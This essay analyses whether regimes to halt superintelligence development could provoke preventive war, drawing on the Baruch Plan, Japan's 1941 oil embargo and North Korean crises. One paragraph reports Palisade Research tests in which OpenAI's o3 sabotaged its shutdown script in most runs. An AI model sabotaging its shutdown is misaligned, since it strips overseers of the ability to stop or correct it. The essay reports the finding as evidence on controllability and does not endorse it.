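Dodge and Hochberg believe, in effect, that China would do best if it kept racing to develop AI while the United States held back. They argue that the rule of law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare the cheating they expect to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles and to Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. In their view, inspectors could not catch it because the same AI model can both write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack.

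That example is about how people use a finished model. A halt to superintelligence would restrict the training of new models, and a government cannot easily hide a data centre large enough for that. Katzke and Futerman are more convincing on this point as long as training needs such sites.

The value of winning in secret is harder to settle. A Chinese government might value a hidden lead very highly if it were sure it could control superintelligence, but would value it much less if it had doubts. Dodge and Hochberg report grounds for doubt. In tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it was not explicitly told to allow the shutdown, and in 7 of 100 when it was. Dodge and Hochberg do not treat this as a reason for China to hold back. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General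 Intelligence*, finds that adding shared dangers of this kind to models of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

If Dodge and Hochberg are right, China would gladly join the regime and cheat, so the usual worry about states outside the regime would not apply to it. The United States would then have the motive for preventive action, once it realised that China was secretly overtaking it.

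Dodge and Hochberg's own proposal carries a more familiar risk, that a state denied the technology will go to war over it. They want the United States to deny advanced AI to China and its allies as broadly as possible while developing its own as fast as it can. They write that states value some interests so highly that they will "risk or pursue wars" for them, but they do not ask whether China might do so if cut off in this way. The absence of a Chinese attack so far is not very reassuring, because the present controls leak and so hurt China much less than the complete denial they recommend would. They describe restricted chips allegedly smuggled through Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought access to others through cloud services.

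### Who accepts limits, and who could fight

The balance between fear removed and fear added depends on which states the rules restrict. The table compares four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who has a preventive motive | Who has the means |
|---|---|---|
| All states accept the same limits | A state that expected to win the race; members that suspect cheating | The leading powers |
| The leader exempts itself | Rivals that the leader is leaving behind; the leader, if a rival starts to catch up | The leader and its nuclear-armed rivals |
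| Two superpowers halt and police the rest | Third countries with their own AI ambitions | Russia and very few others |
| Middle powers try to bind the superpowers | A superpower that loses supplies; middle powers that fear its AI | The superpowers |

The front-runner loses the most under equal limits, because it gives up a chance of dominance. It could fight, but it doesn't need to, because it can refuse to sign. The remaining danger is that one member comes to believe another is cheating.

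A control regime is most dangerous when it exempts the leading state. Rivals lose their supplies while the leader continues towards superintelligence, so the regime only adds to their fears. If those rivals are China and Russia, they can also do the leader terrible harm. The leader may be tempted to strike as well. Burdette and Demelash find that preventive war is relatively more likely as an attempt to preserve a monopoly on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks) than to prevent one.

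The NPT is the closest precedent for two superpowers policing everyone else, though neither gave up its own weapons. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to coerce some states into compliance, which was feasible only if most others complied voluntarily. In a discussion published by ISSF, the reviewer Nuti thinks they pay too little attention to Soviet worries about a West German bomb and to the effect of the superpowers' mutual vulnerability. On either account, the two rivals cooperated because each feared the spread of nuclear weapons.

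If the United States and China did the same for AI, most outsiders would have little hope of resisting them by force. Russia is the obvious exception because of its nuclear arsenal. But Russia trails both countries in AI, and a halt would stop them from pulling further ahead. It would object more to being policed than to losing power. The arrangement would also last only as long as the United States and China cooperated. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that great-power competition is already eroding the cooperation behind the nuclear regime.

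Middle powers, countries with large economies but little chance of building superintelligence first, have strong reasons to be afraid and few military options. Forethought, a research organisation, published advice that they should demand a pause if the United States approaches total dominance, though it acknowledges that Washington may refuse. It also suggests they demand a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them.

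Middle powers do have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML, for instance, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. If a coalition of middle powers withheld such equipment, a superpower would be the state outside the regime, with a grievance and ample means to act on it. It would probably first try tariffs, private deals with individual members, or threats to withdraw its military protection. Because it has so many other ways to apply pressure, it would have less need to go to war.

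### Outsiders and declining powers that did not attack

Britain gave way in several disputes with the United States as the Americans overtook it around 1900. In 1901, for example, it agreed that they could build and control a Central American canal on their own. Britain's loss of relative power was large but took decades, and a war would have put Canada at risk.

The Soviet Union is a better test, because its loss was large and fast. It lost its allies in eastern Europe in 1989 and ceased to exist in 1991, with tens of thousands of nuclear weapons in its arsenal. But attacking the West would have been suicidal, and would not have repaired the Soviet economy or kept the republics together. The arsenal also meant that Soviet leaders could be weak without expecting an invasion. Fearon makes a similar argument about states that fall behind in AI.

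Peaceful cases like those of Britain and the Soviet Union may be the minority. In *Destined for War* (2017), Graham Allison counted sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, though critics dispute how he chose and classified the cases. A state outside a control regime would also be losing power because of rules that foreign governments could cancel, which was not true of Britain or the Soviet Union.

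India, Pakistan and Israel are closer parallels because they stayed outside an actual regime, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The belief that the regime would weaken Israel was probably false. Israel seems to have built its first weapons before the treaty opened for signature in 1968, and the treaty restrained its enemies, including Iraq, Syria and eventually Egypt.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main exporting countries formed a group to restrict nuclear sales. The restrictions slowed India's programme but did not stop it. India tested weapons again in 1998, and the exporters granted it an exemption in 2008. Pakistan also faced sanctions and still built a bomb. For both countries, the loss was too small and slow to be worth a war, let alone one with a superpower.

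The sponsors also accommodated states they could not persuade. Bell et al. (2023) list American deals that kept the Israeli, South African and Pakistani arsenals opaque, which let Washington avoid a confrontation over them. Verdier argues more generally in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* that the superpowers could do best by mixing threats and bribes, even though this left some states outside the regime.

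Nearly all five beliefs failed in these cases, so it is impossible to tell which failure kept the peace. India, Pakistan and Israel would have had no realistic way to end the treaty by force even if it had hurt them badly. The accommodation they received may also be hard to repeat. The United States disliked the Pakistani bomb but could tolerate it. A coalition that thinks a single superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone cannot offer an outsider the same tolerance, and the outsider's leaders would know this.

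## The Baruch Plan and proposals for preventive war, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, only the United States had atomic bombs. Its government offered to hand them over to an international authority if every other country gave up the right to build them. Some American officers, and a few famous civilians in Britain, wanted to use the bombs, or threaten to, while no other country could retaliate with its own. Both groups expected the monopoly to end and wanted to act before it did.

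### The American plan and the Soviet reply

In January 1946 the US secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked a committee under Dean Acheson for a policy on international control of atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Their proposal, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after Acheson and the consultants' chairman, David Lilienthal.

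The consultants thought a ban policed by inspectors would fail. A country needs much the same mines and reactors for electricity as for bombs, so inspectors would have to guess what a government meant to do with them. The consultants proposed instead that a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Any such plant in a government's hands would be illegal, whatever its stated purpose.

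The scheme also provided for its own collapse. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized those on its own soil would know its rivals could do the same, and any breakout would start from roughly the same position in each country. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, explain that this balance was meant to reassure states that joining would not leave them exposed if the authority broke down.

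*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* asked the United States, the leading state, to bring about its own relative decline. It acknowledged that any plan of control would probably speed up the end of the American monopoly, which would disappear anyway, and that nearly all of the American advantages would be gone once the plan was in full operation.

Byrnes and President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan, and he changed it. Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces his speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violators, and he wanted the five permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto over it. He argued that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and that a long debate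 in the Council would use up the warning time.

Under the Baruch Plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the controls were working and the punishments were in place. Truman insisted on this order and, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, refused any agreement that would eliminate American bombs without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build its own.

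Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, with disarmament first.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report, March 1946 | Baruch, 14 June 1946 | Gromyko, 19 June 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | UN authority owns all uranium and runs all dangerous plants | Authority owns or manages dangerous plants, and licenses and inspects the rest | Treaty bans making, holding and using atomic weapons |
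| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the authority exists | Given up once the whole system works | Destroyed within three months |
| Violators | No set penalties; an illegal plant serves as a warning | Certain punishment, with no veto | Penalties under each country's own laws; veto stays |

Baruch and Gromyko argued mainly about the veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably worthless strategically, because the only real penalty for a great power caught building a bomb was war, and the other powers would have had to decide whether to fight whatever the voting rules were. It would still have mattered to Soviet leaders because, without it, an attack on their country could have had UN authority.

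### How the plan looked from Moscow

Gromyko formally rejected the plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), a Russian account sympathetic to him, stresses that the authority would have decided by majority vote, outside Security Council control, and that the United States had the majority. The account is right about the majority. When the commission voted on 30 December, Peter Kihss of the *New York Herald Tribune* (1946) reported ten votes in favour and none against, with only the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

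Inspection was a second worry. Baruch wanted the authority to survey the world's uranium as one of its earliest tasks, so the Soviet Union would have had to reveal closely guarded facts about its resources before the United States gave up anything of similar value. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have stopped the process halfway and lost little.

Inspectors might also have helped American bombers find their targets. Between April and June 1946, while Baruch was preparing his speech, American officers drafted a war plan called Pincher. It called for a prompt air offensive with atomic bombs against Soviet transport, oil, and tank and ball-bearing factories, according to *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000). Even without seeing the plan, Soviet officials could have guessed that foreigners travelling freely around their country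 would notice such targets.

The third problem was that the Americans could not give up their knowledge of how to build a bomb. Baruch offered to share enough information immediately for countries to discuss the plan, more after they had ratified the treaty, and the rest as each stage of control took effect. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, so Soviet scientists would have had to stop work on a bomb before they had built one. If the system broke down, the United States could therefore have rearmed first, a danger that the economist Thomas Schelling later found in disarmament generally.

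Gromyko's answer to American complaints about cheating was weak. In August he argued that Washington greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation between nations could guarantee control, according to a press report in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, one of the Soviet delegation's scientific advisers, warned his superiors in October that the Soviet Union appeared to oppose the whole idea of verification.

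Stalin then made a concession. *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway for the Wilson Center, uses cables from Stalin's files to describe his exchange with his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 7 November Molotov suggested adding permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, to the Soviet proposals, and Stalin approved the idea two days later. But the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

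Holloway does not take the concession as a sign that Stalin wanted a deal. In August 1945, ten months before Baruch spoke, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. He also wanted to stop the United States from gaining politically from its monopoly, so it made sense to attack the American plan while offering a coherent alternative. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Gromyko's recollection is not the best evidence, because he was a loyal diplomat, but the date of the crash programme supports it.

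Baruch's changes probably made it easier for Stalin to refuse, but they probably did not cause his refusal. Even the original Acheson-Lilienthal version would have required him to open his country to a foreign authority and stop his atomic bomb programme. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the talks had too many reasons to fail for any single one to be decisive, and they note that by mid-1946 the Americans too were negotiating mostly for propaganda.

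In October 1946, Molotov warned the UN General Assembly that if the Americans kept their bombs, the other side might also turn out to have atomic bombs, "and perhaps something else". He was threatening to catch up, not to attack anyone for setting up an international authority.

### Arguments for using the monopoly

General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime project to build the bomb, wrote a memorandum on the future of the army in January 1946. He argued that a truly realistic United States would not let any foreign power have atomic weapons unless it was a firm ally that Americans trusted completely. If another country started to make them, the United States would destroy its capacity to do so before it became a threat. He offered a tough, enforceable world agreement to outlaw the weapons as the alternative. But Groves was in no hurry. He had argued in 1945 that the Soviet Union would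 need twenty years to build a bomb, according to OSTI, the technical information office of the US Department of Energy.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to combine Groves's two options by using the threat of war to obtain the agreement. He told the Royal Empire Society in London in December 1947 that the West should form a strong alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join and threaten war if it refused. Strategists call such a threat compellence because it is meant to make a state do something, unlike deterrence, which is meant to keep a state from acting.

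*Bertrand Russell and Preventive War* (Perkins, 1994) separates three positions: that the West should attack the Soviet Union, that it should threaten to attack and expect the Soviet Union to give way, and that it should make the threat even though the Soviet Union would probably refuse. Perkins finds that Russell publicly held the second position from 1945 to 1947 but never held the first, although commentators have often accused him of simply wanting to bomb Moscow. In an October 1945 article, Russell wrote that a world government could go to war with a state that refused to join only if persuasion had failed, the war could be won without complete exhaustion, the government was democratic, and the purpose was to make future wars less likely.

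By 1948, after the communist coup in Czechoslovakia, Russell was less hopeful. He wrote in a private letter that May, "I do not think the Russians will yield without war", yet he still endorsed the threat. Perkins counts this as the only time he took the third position. The distinction matters less for judging the policy than for judging Russell, because a threat of war that its author expects to succeed still leads to war if he is wrong. Russell said in 1959 that nobody should make such a threat without being prepared to carry it out.

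In April 1948 Winston Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless the Soviet Union left Berlin and eastern Germany. He wanted to use the atomic monopoly for the narrower purpose of settling Germany's future, and his ultimatum did not include a control regime.

The American military came closest to changing official policy in December 1947. A board that had studied the atomic tests at Bikini Atoll recommended that the United States redefine aggression so that its forces could strike before an enemy did serious damage. According to Gentile, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, bracketed the recommendation for Truman's attention and agreed that he should consider it. The wording was broad enough to cover both pre-emption and prevention.

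Perkins goes further and writes that the Pentagon had secret plans for surprise nuclear attacks, including one called Broiler. Gentile, who worked from the plans, describes Broiler as a plan for fighting a war with the Soviet Union through early atomic bombing, and he concludes that preventive war never became official policy. Gentile's reading is more convincing, because officers had to plan how to fight such a war whether or not the president meant to start one.

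In "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argued that preventive-war thinking was far more common in Washington than scholars had supposed, and that it outlasted the American nuclear monopoly, continuing until 1954 as officials watched the American lead shrink. His later essay "Making Grand Strategy" (1999)uses NSC-68, the main American strategy paper of 1950, as an example of the aggressive aims of the time. NSC-68 called for a military lead large enough to force the Soviet Union back without fighting, but the government never carried the strategy out.

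### Why governments declined

The American atomic monopoly gave the United States less military power than it seemed to. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the country had fewer than twenty bombs in 1947, and there were a great many Soviet targets. The *Harmon Report*, written by a committee of American officers in May 1949, estimated that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities, home to 28 million people, would destroy 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industry. But it concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender, and would make most of its people more willing to fight.

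The Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe, since the United States had sent most of its soldiers home after 1945. Britain was especially exposed. Clement Attlee's government never took up Russell's idea or Churchill's, and chose to build a British bomb instead. NSC-68 rejected preventive war partly on the grounds that the Kremlin would survive the first blow and could then dominate most of Europe and Asia.

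Leaders also had moral objections. Truman wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile warns that Truman wrote this later, when deterrence had become the accepted doctrine, and that planners in the 1940s thought more about winning a war than deterring one. But Gentile also says that preventive war never became policy partly because of the belief that America should not strike first.

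In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a public speech that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". The administration disowned the speech. Soon after, General Orvil Anderson, head of the Air War College, recommended a preventive attack in an interview, and the air force chief of staff removed him from his post.

### Control without Soviet consent

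Albert Einstein also wanted a world authority that could start without the Soviet Union, but unlike Russell, he hoped to attract the Soviet Union rather than frighten it. In an open letter to the UN General Assembly in October 1947, he proposed that if sincere efforts to include the Soviet Union failed, the other countries should form a partial world government. He wanted it to cover at least two thirds of the world's main industrial and economic areas, so that it would be strong enough to give up military secrecy. It would let the Soviet Union join at any time as a full equal and would invite observers from non-member governments to its meetings.

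Four prominent Soviet scientists, led by the physicist Sergei Vavilov, replied in the Moscow magazine *New Times* that November. They called world government a front for the supremacy of capitalist monopolies, and recalled that foreign armies had invaded their country after the revolution. They did not think Einstein was an imperialist, but they wrote that his plan to go ahead without the Soviet Union differed little from real imperialists' wish to replace the UN after failing to turn it into an American tool.

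Einstein answered in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948. He accepted that the Russians had reasons for distrust, but found it strange that people who so passionately opposed anarchy in economic life defended it in international politics, under the name of unlimited sovereignty. He thought avoiding total destruction had to come before every other aim.

The Soviet scientists could hardly have published a favourable reply under Stalin, so their letter is poor evidence of what they privately thought. Their objection is still a serious one. Einstein offered open membership and equal rights, but a communist state that joined would have been in a small minority under a government with its own army. Gromyko had raised the same difficulty about Baruch's authority. Einstein's proposals for observers and an end to secrecy might have calmed the fear of a surprise attack, but they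 would not have eased the fear of losing every vote.

The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked the idea of world government in "The Illusion of World Government" (1949). He argued that nobody can create a government by decree, and that a government can do only a little to unite people who are not already a community. Its police depend on people who broadly trust one another and accept its authority. He thought fear of the bomb could not replace that trust. He knew of no peoples in history who had formed a community because they feared each other, though many had united against a common enemy.

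Niebuhr's argument is stronger against a world government than against a treaty on a single technology. The superpowers cooperated on the NPT because both feared proliferation, which fits his remark about common enemies fairly well. In the 1940s the United States and the Soviet Union had no such shared fear, because they were worried about each other.

### Why neither side attacked

Soviet leaders had good reason to believe two of the five things that could lead an outsider to use force: that the Baruch Plan would weaken their country, if only by ending its bomb programme, and that they could not rely on American promises about the later stages. But the plan would have weakened them only if they signed it. They could abstain in the commission, keep their Security Council veto for later and go on building their bomb, so a war would have gained them nothing. It would also have been extremely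 dangerous, because their army could threaten Paris but not the American bomb factories, while American bombers could reach Soviet cities from bases in Britain.

The United States had far better means. According to the theory, it also had a motive, because a Soviet bomb would cause a large shift in power that no Soviet promise could make harmless. But it was not confident that an attack would work without intolerable consequences. It may also have held back partly because it overestimated how much time it had. In 1948, American intelligence put the most likely date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949.

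That mistake cannot be the whole explanation, because Truman did not attack after the test either, when the Soviet stockpile was still small. By then a war would have been more destructive. Time's *Background For War* (1950) put the stockpile at between ten and sixty bombs, enough for devastating retaliation, and expected the Soviet army to take western Europe while the two sides exchanged atomic attacks.

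Any of these reasons might have been enough to keep the peace, and we cannot tell from a single case which of them was. The political scientist George Quester wrote a book, *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), about why the United States did not use its nuclear advantage to preserve its monopoly, and Blackwell writes in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* that Quester left no hypothesis unexamined. Zaidi and Dafoe advise readers to learn from how the people involved reasoned and to put less weight on the outcome, since one large shock could have changed it. The danger of war also had other sources. Trachtenberg thinks the most serious quarrel of the Cold War was over the future of Germany.

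The evidence is limited mainly because nobody tried what Russell and Einstein had proposed. The ten governments that voted for Baruch's plan did not set up the authority without the Soviet Union, so Stalin never had to decide whether to fight it. The United States and Britain came closest to control without his consent when they tried, from 1944, to buy up the world's best uranium, above all from the Belgian Congo. Groves's forecast of twenty years rested largely on the belief that the Soviet Union had little good ore of its own. Stalin responded by opening mines in eastern Germany and Czechoslovakia, which his army had occupied for other reasons.

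## Cutting off supplies: Japan's oil, North Korea and AI chips

In the summer of 1941, the United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped selling oil to Japan, and its leaders faced something close to the choice that Stalin was spared. By 8 December Japan was at war with all three. Withholding supplies is more likely to put an outside state's leaders on a deadline than anything else a regime can do to hurt that state.

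Japan's rivals imposed the oil embargo without accepting any limits on themselves, and they were rearming quickly. American limits on AI chips today are much the same, and only the UN sanctions on North Korea come close to a binding regime. These cases therefore help in judging what a loss of supplies does to a state, but they help little in judging inspections or a freeze that applies to everyone.

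### How a shrinking stock creates a deadline

A country that loses its supply of fuel can still fight until its stock runs out, but each month it waits shortens the war it can fight. Its leaders therefore have to decide whether to go to war well before the stock is gone. Suppose the country has enough fuel for 20 months of peace, war burns fuel twice as fast, and capturing new oilfields would take six months of fighting. The campaign would use as much fuel as 12 months of peace, so it would have to start within eight months of the cut-off. If war burns fuel three times as fast as peace, the campaign would have to start within two months.

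In the simple model of preventive war, a country whose rival has cut off its fuel has a lower chance of winning every month, even if the rival builds nothing. The rival can stop this decline at any time by selling fuel again. But it will want something in return, and the country that needs the fuel has to believe that the sales will continue.

In the model in *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018), a weak state needs resources from a market that a stronger state dominates. Once the weak state has invested and produced something, the stronger state can take part of the return through tariffs or sanctions, and it cannot credibly promise not to. The weak state expects to keep only what it could win by fighting, so it invests too little. This underinvestment wastes wealth during peace, and the two states may fight if peace would waste more than war.

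In a made-up example, output is 20 times the square root of investment. A state that kept all its output would invest 100, produce 200 and gain 100. A state with a 30 percent chance of winning a war expects to keep 30 percent of its output, so it invests 9 and produces 60, and the two states together gain only 51. With a 60 percent chance, it invests 36 and produces 120, for a joint gain of 84. Peace therefore wastes 49 when the state's chance of winning is 30 percent and 16 when it is 60 percent, so the weaker state has more reason to fight.

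That conclusion holds even for a weak state that is growing, whereas in Fearon's and Powell's models a rising state prefers to wait. Japan was weak but growing, and its economy went from 15 percent of the size of the American economy in 1929 to 23 percent in 1940.

### Japan leaves the naval treaty

Japan had also belonged to a real control regime, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed it three tons of battleships and aircraft carriers for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. On 29 December 1934 its ambassador in Washington, Hiroshi Saito, gave notice that Japan would leave the treaty. In his covering note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, he objected to the whole system of ratios and denied that Japan intended to enlarge its navy.

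The US secretary of state, Cordell Hull, replied the same day in a *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*. He regretted the decision but accepted that any nation could decline to renew a treaty, and said that disarmament could succeed only through voluntary agreements. The London *Times*, quoted in a news report headed *Naval Treaty*, said the event was grave but that everyone had foreseen it. The treaty ended on 31 December 1936, and nobody used force to keep Japan in it or to punish Japan for leaving.

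Leaving the naval treaty turned out badly for Japan, because the treaty had limited the American navy too. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the fleet by 70 percent, with 18 new aircraft carriers among the ships. According to Jeffrey Record's *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (2009), Japanese planners forecast that their navy's tonnage would fall from 70 percent of the American total in late 1941 to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. These figures are not strictly comparable with the treaty's ratio, which covered only the largest ships, but Japan was clearly heading for something much worse than the 60 percent it had rejected as unfair.

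### From the asset freeze to Pearl Harbor

Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and at least three quarters of the imports came from the United States. Its invasion of China in 1937 had turned into a long war that drained its reserves, and in September 1940 it allied with Germany and Italy. Washington responded by restricting trade in stages, ending sales of aviation fuel in July 1940, scrap iron in September, and later steel and copper. President Roosevelt let ordinary oil sales continue because he thought a complete cut-off would drive Japan to attack the Dutch East Indies (now Indonesia), the only other convenient source.

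Japan's oil talks with the Dutch East Indies broke down in June 1941. On 2 July Japan's leaders, meeting in the emperor's presence, decided to move troops into southern French Indochina, from which they could threaten both the Dutch colony and British Malaya. The troops went in late that month. On 26 July Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States, so Japan needed American permission for every dollar it spent there. He described the freeze as a noose that he would give "a jerk now and then".

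The officials who issued the permits refused every Japanese application. Several of them wanted a total embargo, including Dean Acheson, who would later chair the committee on atomic energy. Roosevelt found out in August that no oil was leaving and let the decision stand, for reasons that Record finds unclear.

Acheson thought that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. According to a 1941 U.S. State Department memorandum, Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union had made Japan less likely to answer an oil embargo by attacking the Dutch East Indies, since Japan would be open to attack from all sides. Joseph Grew, the American ambassador in Tokyo, knew the country better and warned in early November that Japan might risk national suicide rather than give in to foreign pressure.

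The embargo completely surprised the Japanese government, according to *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, a history that former Japanese officers compiled after the war. The officers write that Japan moved into Indochina to frighten the Dutch into selling it oil.

| Who, and when in 1941 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Teiichi Suzuki, head of the Planning Board, late July | Japan collapses within two years if the blockade lasts |
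| Admiral Osami Nagano, navy chief of staff, soon after the freeze | Enough oil to keep the fleet at war for a year and a half |
| Suzuki, 6 September | Liquid fuel runs out by June or July 1942, even with strict limits on civilians |
| Hideki Tojo, prime minister, early November | No petroleum for military use in two years |

The estimates differ by more than a year, but under all of them Japan's leaders had the same reason to hurry. They still considered waiting. *Conclusions Reached After Study*, a record of their discussions from 23 to 30 October, compares an immediate attack with one in March 1942. March looked better diplomatically because Germany would have weakened the Soviet Union further and Britain would have more fronts to defend. The military objections outweighed these advantages. Allied air strength in the Philippines, Malaya and the Dutch East Indies had grown by more than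 10 percent in two months, and about 4,000 more soldiers were reaching the Philippines and Malaya every month. The leaders concluded that the war should start in early December at the latest.

Japan could have had its oil back if it had met the United States' demands to leave China and Indochina and give up its alliance with Germany and Italy. A paper for the emperor in September described the commitment problem as Japan's government saw it. It argued that concessions would be useless because a stronger United States would demand more and more, until Japan lay "prostrate at the feet of the United States".

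Japan's ambassador, Admiral Kichisaburo Nomura, proposed a smaller bargain in which both sides would return to their positions before the move into Indochina and the embargo. The heads of the US Army and Navy liked the idea because it would give them more time to strengthen their defences in the Pacific, but the US government did not agree to it. The truce would have stopped the drain on Japan's oil but not the growth of the American navy, so it might only have postponed the war.

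Few of Japan's leaders expected to defeat the United States outright. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had said in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year but had no confidence in a war of two or three years. Japan planned to seize the oil of the Dutch East Indies, fortify the islands of the western Pacific and inflict such heavy losses that the Americans would settle.

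### Did the embargo cause the war?

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in "The Origins of the Pacific War" (1988), rejects the common view that Japan's decision was mad. He describes "a prolonged, agonizing debate between two repugnant alternatives", and Record quotes this description with approval. Japan's leaders held all five beliefs that make a case for force. They thought the embargo would weaken their country badly and soon, they did not trust American promises, they saw oilfields they could capture, and they persuaded themselves that they could bear the consequences.

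But some of those beliefs were poorly founded. Many officers thought Americans were too soft for a long war, and the leaders avoided openly discussing what defeat would mean. The October study also concluded that Japan could not possibly fight the Dutch and British without fighting the United States. Roosevelt was much less sure. He worried that Japan would attack only the European colonies and that Congress would then refuse to declare war. Japan may therefore have given up its best chance of getting the oil without going to war with the United States.

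The rival view is that Japan had set its course before the embargo. Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, traces the plan to expand into south-east Asia back to a government programme of 1936. After Germany conquered France and the Netherlands in 1940, their colonies in Asia were almost defenceless. Japan began training three divisions for the tropics that December, and Yamamoto had his staff working on plans to attack Pearl Harbor in January 1941. On 2 July 1941, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japan's leaders resolved not to be deterred by the possibility of war with Britain and the United States. The war in China also made an agreement with Washington very unlikely, even without an embargo.

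However, *Shift of Emphasis* reports that by March 1941 the navy had made only an extremely rough study of a total war with both countries, and that the government still hoped to avoid one. Former officers had an obvious motive for writing that the war was forced on them. Morton partly supports their account. He finds that Japan had no strategy for attacking a Western coalition until mid-August, after the embargo, but he took some of his evidence from the same history.

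The embargo is most convincing as an explanation of when Japan went to war. Noguchi (2007) argues in *Theory of Power Shifts and the Pacific War* that only a theory of shifting power can account for the timing. Japan's ambitions explain why it was in conflict with the United States, and the German victories explain why the colonies looked easy to take. Japan might well have moved south without the embargo, but it would have had much less reason to do so before the end of 1941.

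Historians also disagree about American intentions. Record describes officials going further than the president wanted, but Lehmann (2009) argues that the embargo was deliberate and that American policy since the First World War had created Japan's dependence on American oil. If he is right, the Japanese were sensible to fear that dependence. Monteiro and Debs also see the United States as trying to hold back Japan's growth. Their model seems to me to fit Japanese fears better than American motives, because the United States kept selling Japan oil through four years of war in China and stopped only when Japan was about to conquer more territory.

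### North Korea's threats

North Korea has also said that it would treat economic and naval measures as acts of war. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded fuel from a reactor in a way that kept inspectors from working out how much plutonium it had made, and the UN Security Council began to discuss sanctions. North Korea's first official reply threatened "decisive counter-measures" against sanctions but did not mention war. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) circulated this reply to its members as *Statement Dated 1 June 1994 by a Spokesman for the Foreign Ministry* (1994). On 13 June North Korea announced that it was leaving the IAEA and would regard UN sanctions "immediately as a declaration of war", according to The Moscow Times' *World Alarmed as North Korea Leaves IAEA*.

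Both South Korea and the United States took the danger seriously. South Korea's defence minister said at a meeting in April that another war would wipe out his country, according to a record published by the National Security Archive (2014). In PBS's *20 years later commemorating war averted*, an American general is reported to have told President Clinton that a war would mean "one million killed and one trillion spent." On 16 June Clinton decided to send large reinforcements. The Arms Control Association's *The North Korean Nuclear Crisis* points out that this was likely to make North Korea mobilise too, and could have led to a war that neither side wanted.

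Former president Jimmy Carter was in Pyongyang that same day, and his talks with Kim Il Sung ended the crisis. Clinton suspended the threat of sanctions on 22 June, a decision that the Heritage Foundation's *Fixing Jimmy Carter's Mistakes* criticizes. In October North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor in return for fuel oil and two new power reactors. Because the Security Council never imposed the sanctions, it is unknown whether North Korea's threat of war was a bluff, though the threat may have deterred the sanctions.

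In May 2009 South Korea joined the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led group whose members agree to intercept ships suspected of carrying weapons of mass destruction. It joined the day after North Korea's second nuclear test, when more than 90 countries already belonged, VOA reported. North Korea called the decision tantamount to a declaration of war and said the 1953 armistice no longer bound it, according to DW (2009). But it threatened "immediate, strong military measures" only if the South stopped and searched its ships, according to the Philadelphia Inquirer's *N Korea says South nearing an act of war* (2009).

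The UN Security Council tightened sanctions on North Korea on 12 June 2009, but its resolution did not allow a ship to be boarded if the crew objected, Admiral Mullen, chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, told The Washington Times (2009). The US Navy followed a North Korean freighter, the *Kang Nam 1*, until it turned back, but did not search it by force. Fox News' *U.S. Admiral Praises North Korean Ship Surveillance Effort* noted that outside observers did not know why the ship had turned back. In 2011 the master of another ship, the *Light*, refused to let Americans on board and sailed home without being searched, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Navy Turns Back North Korean Ship*.

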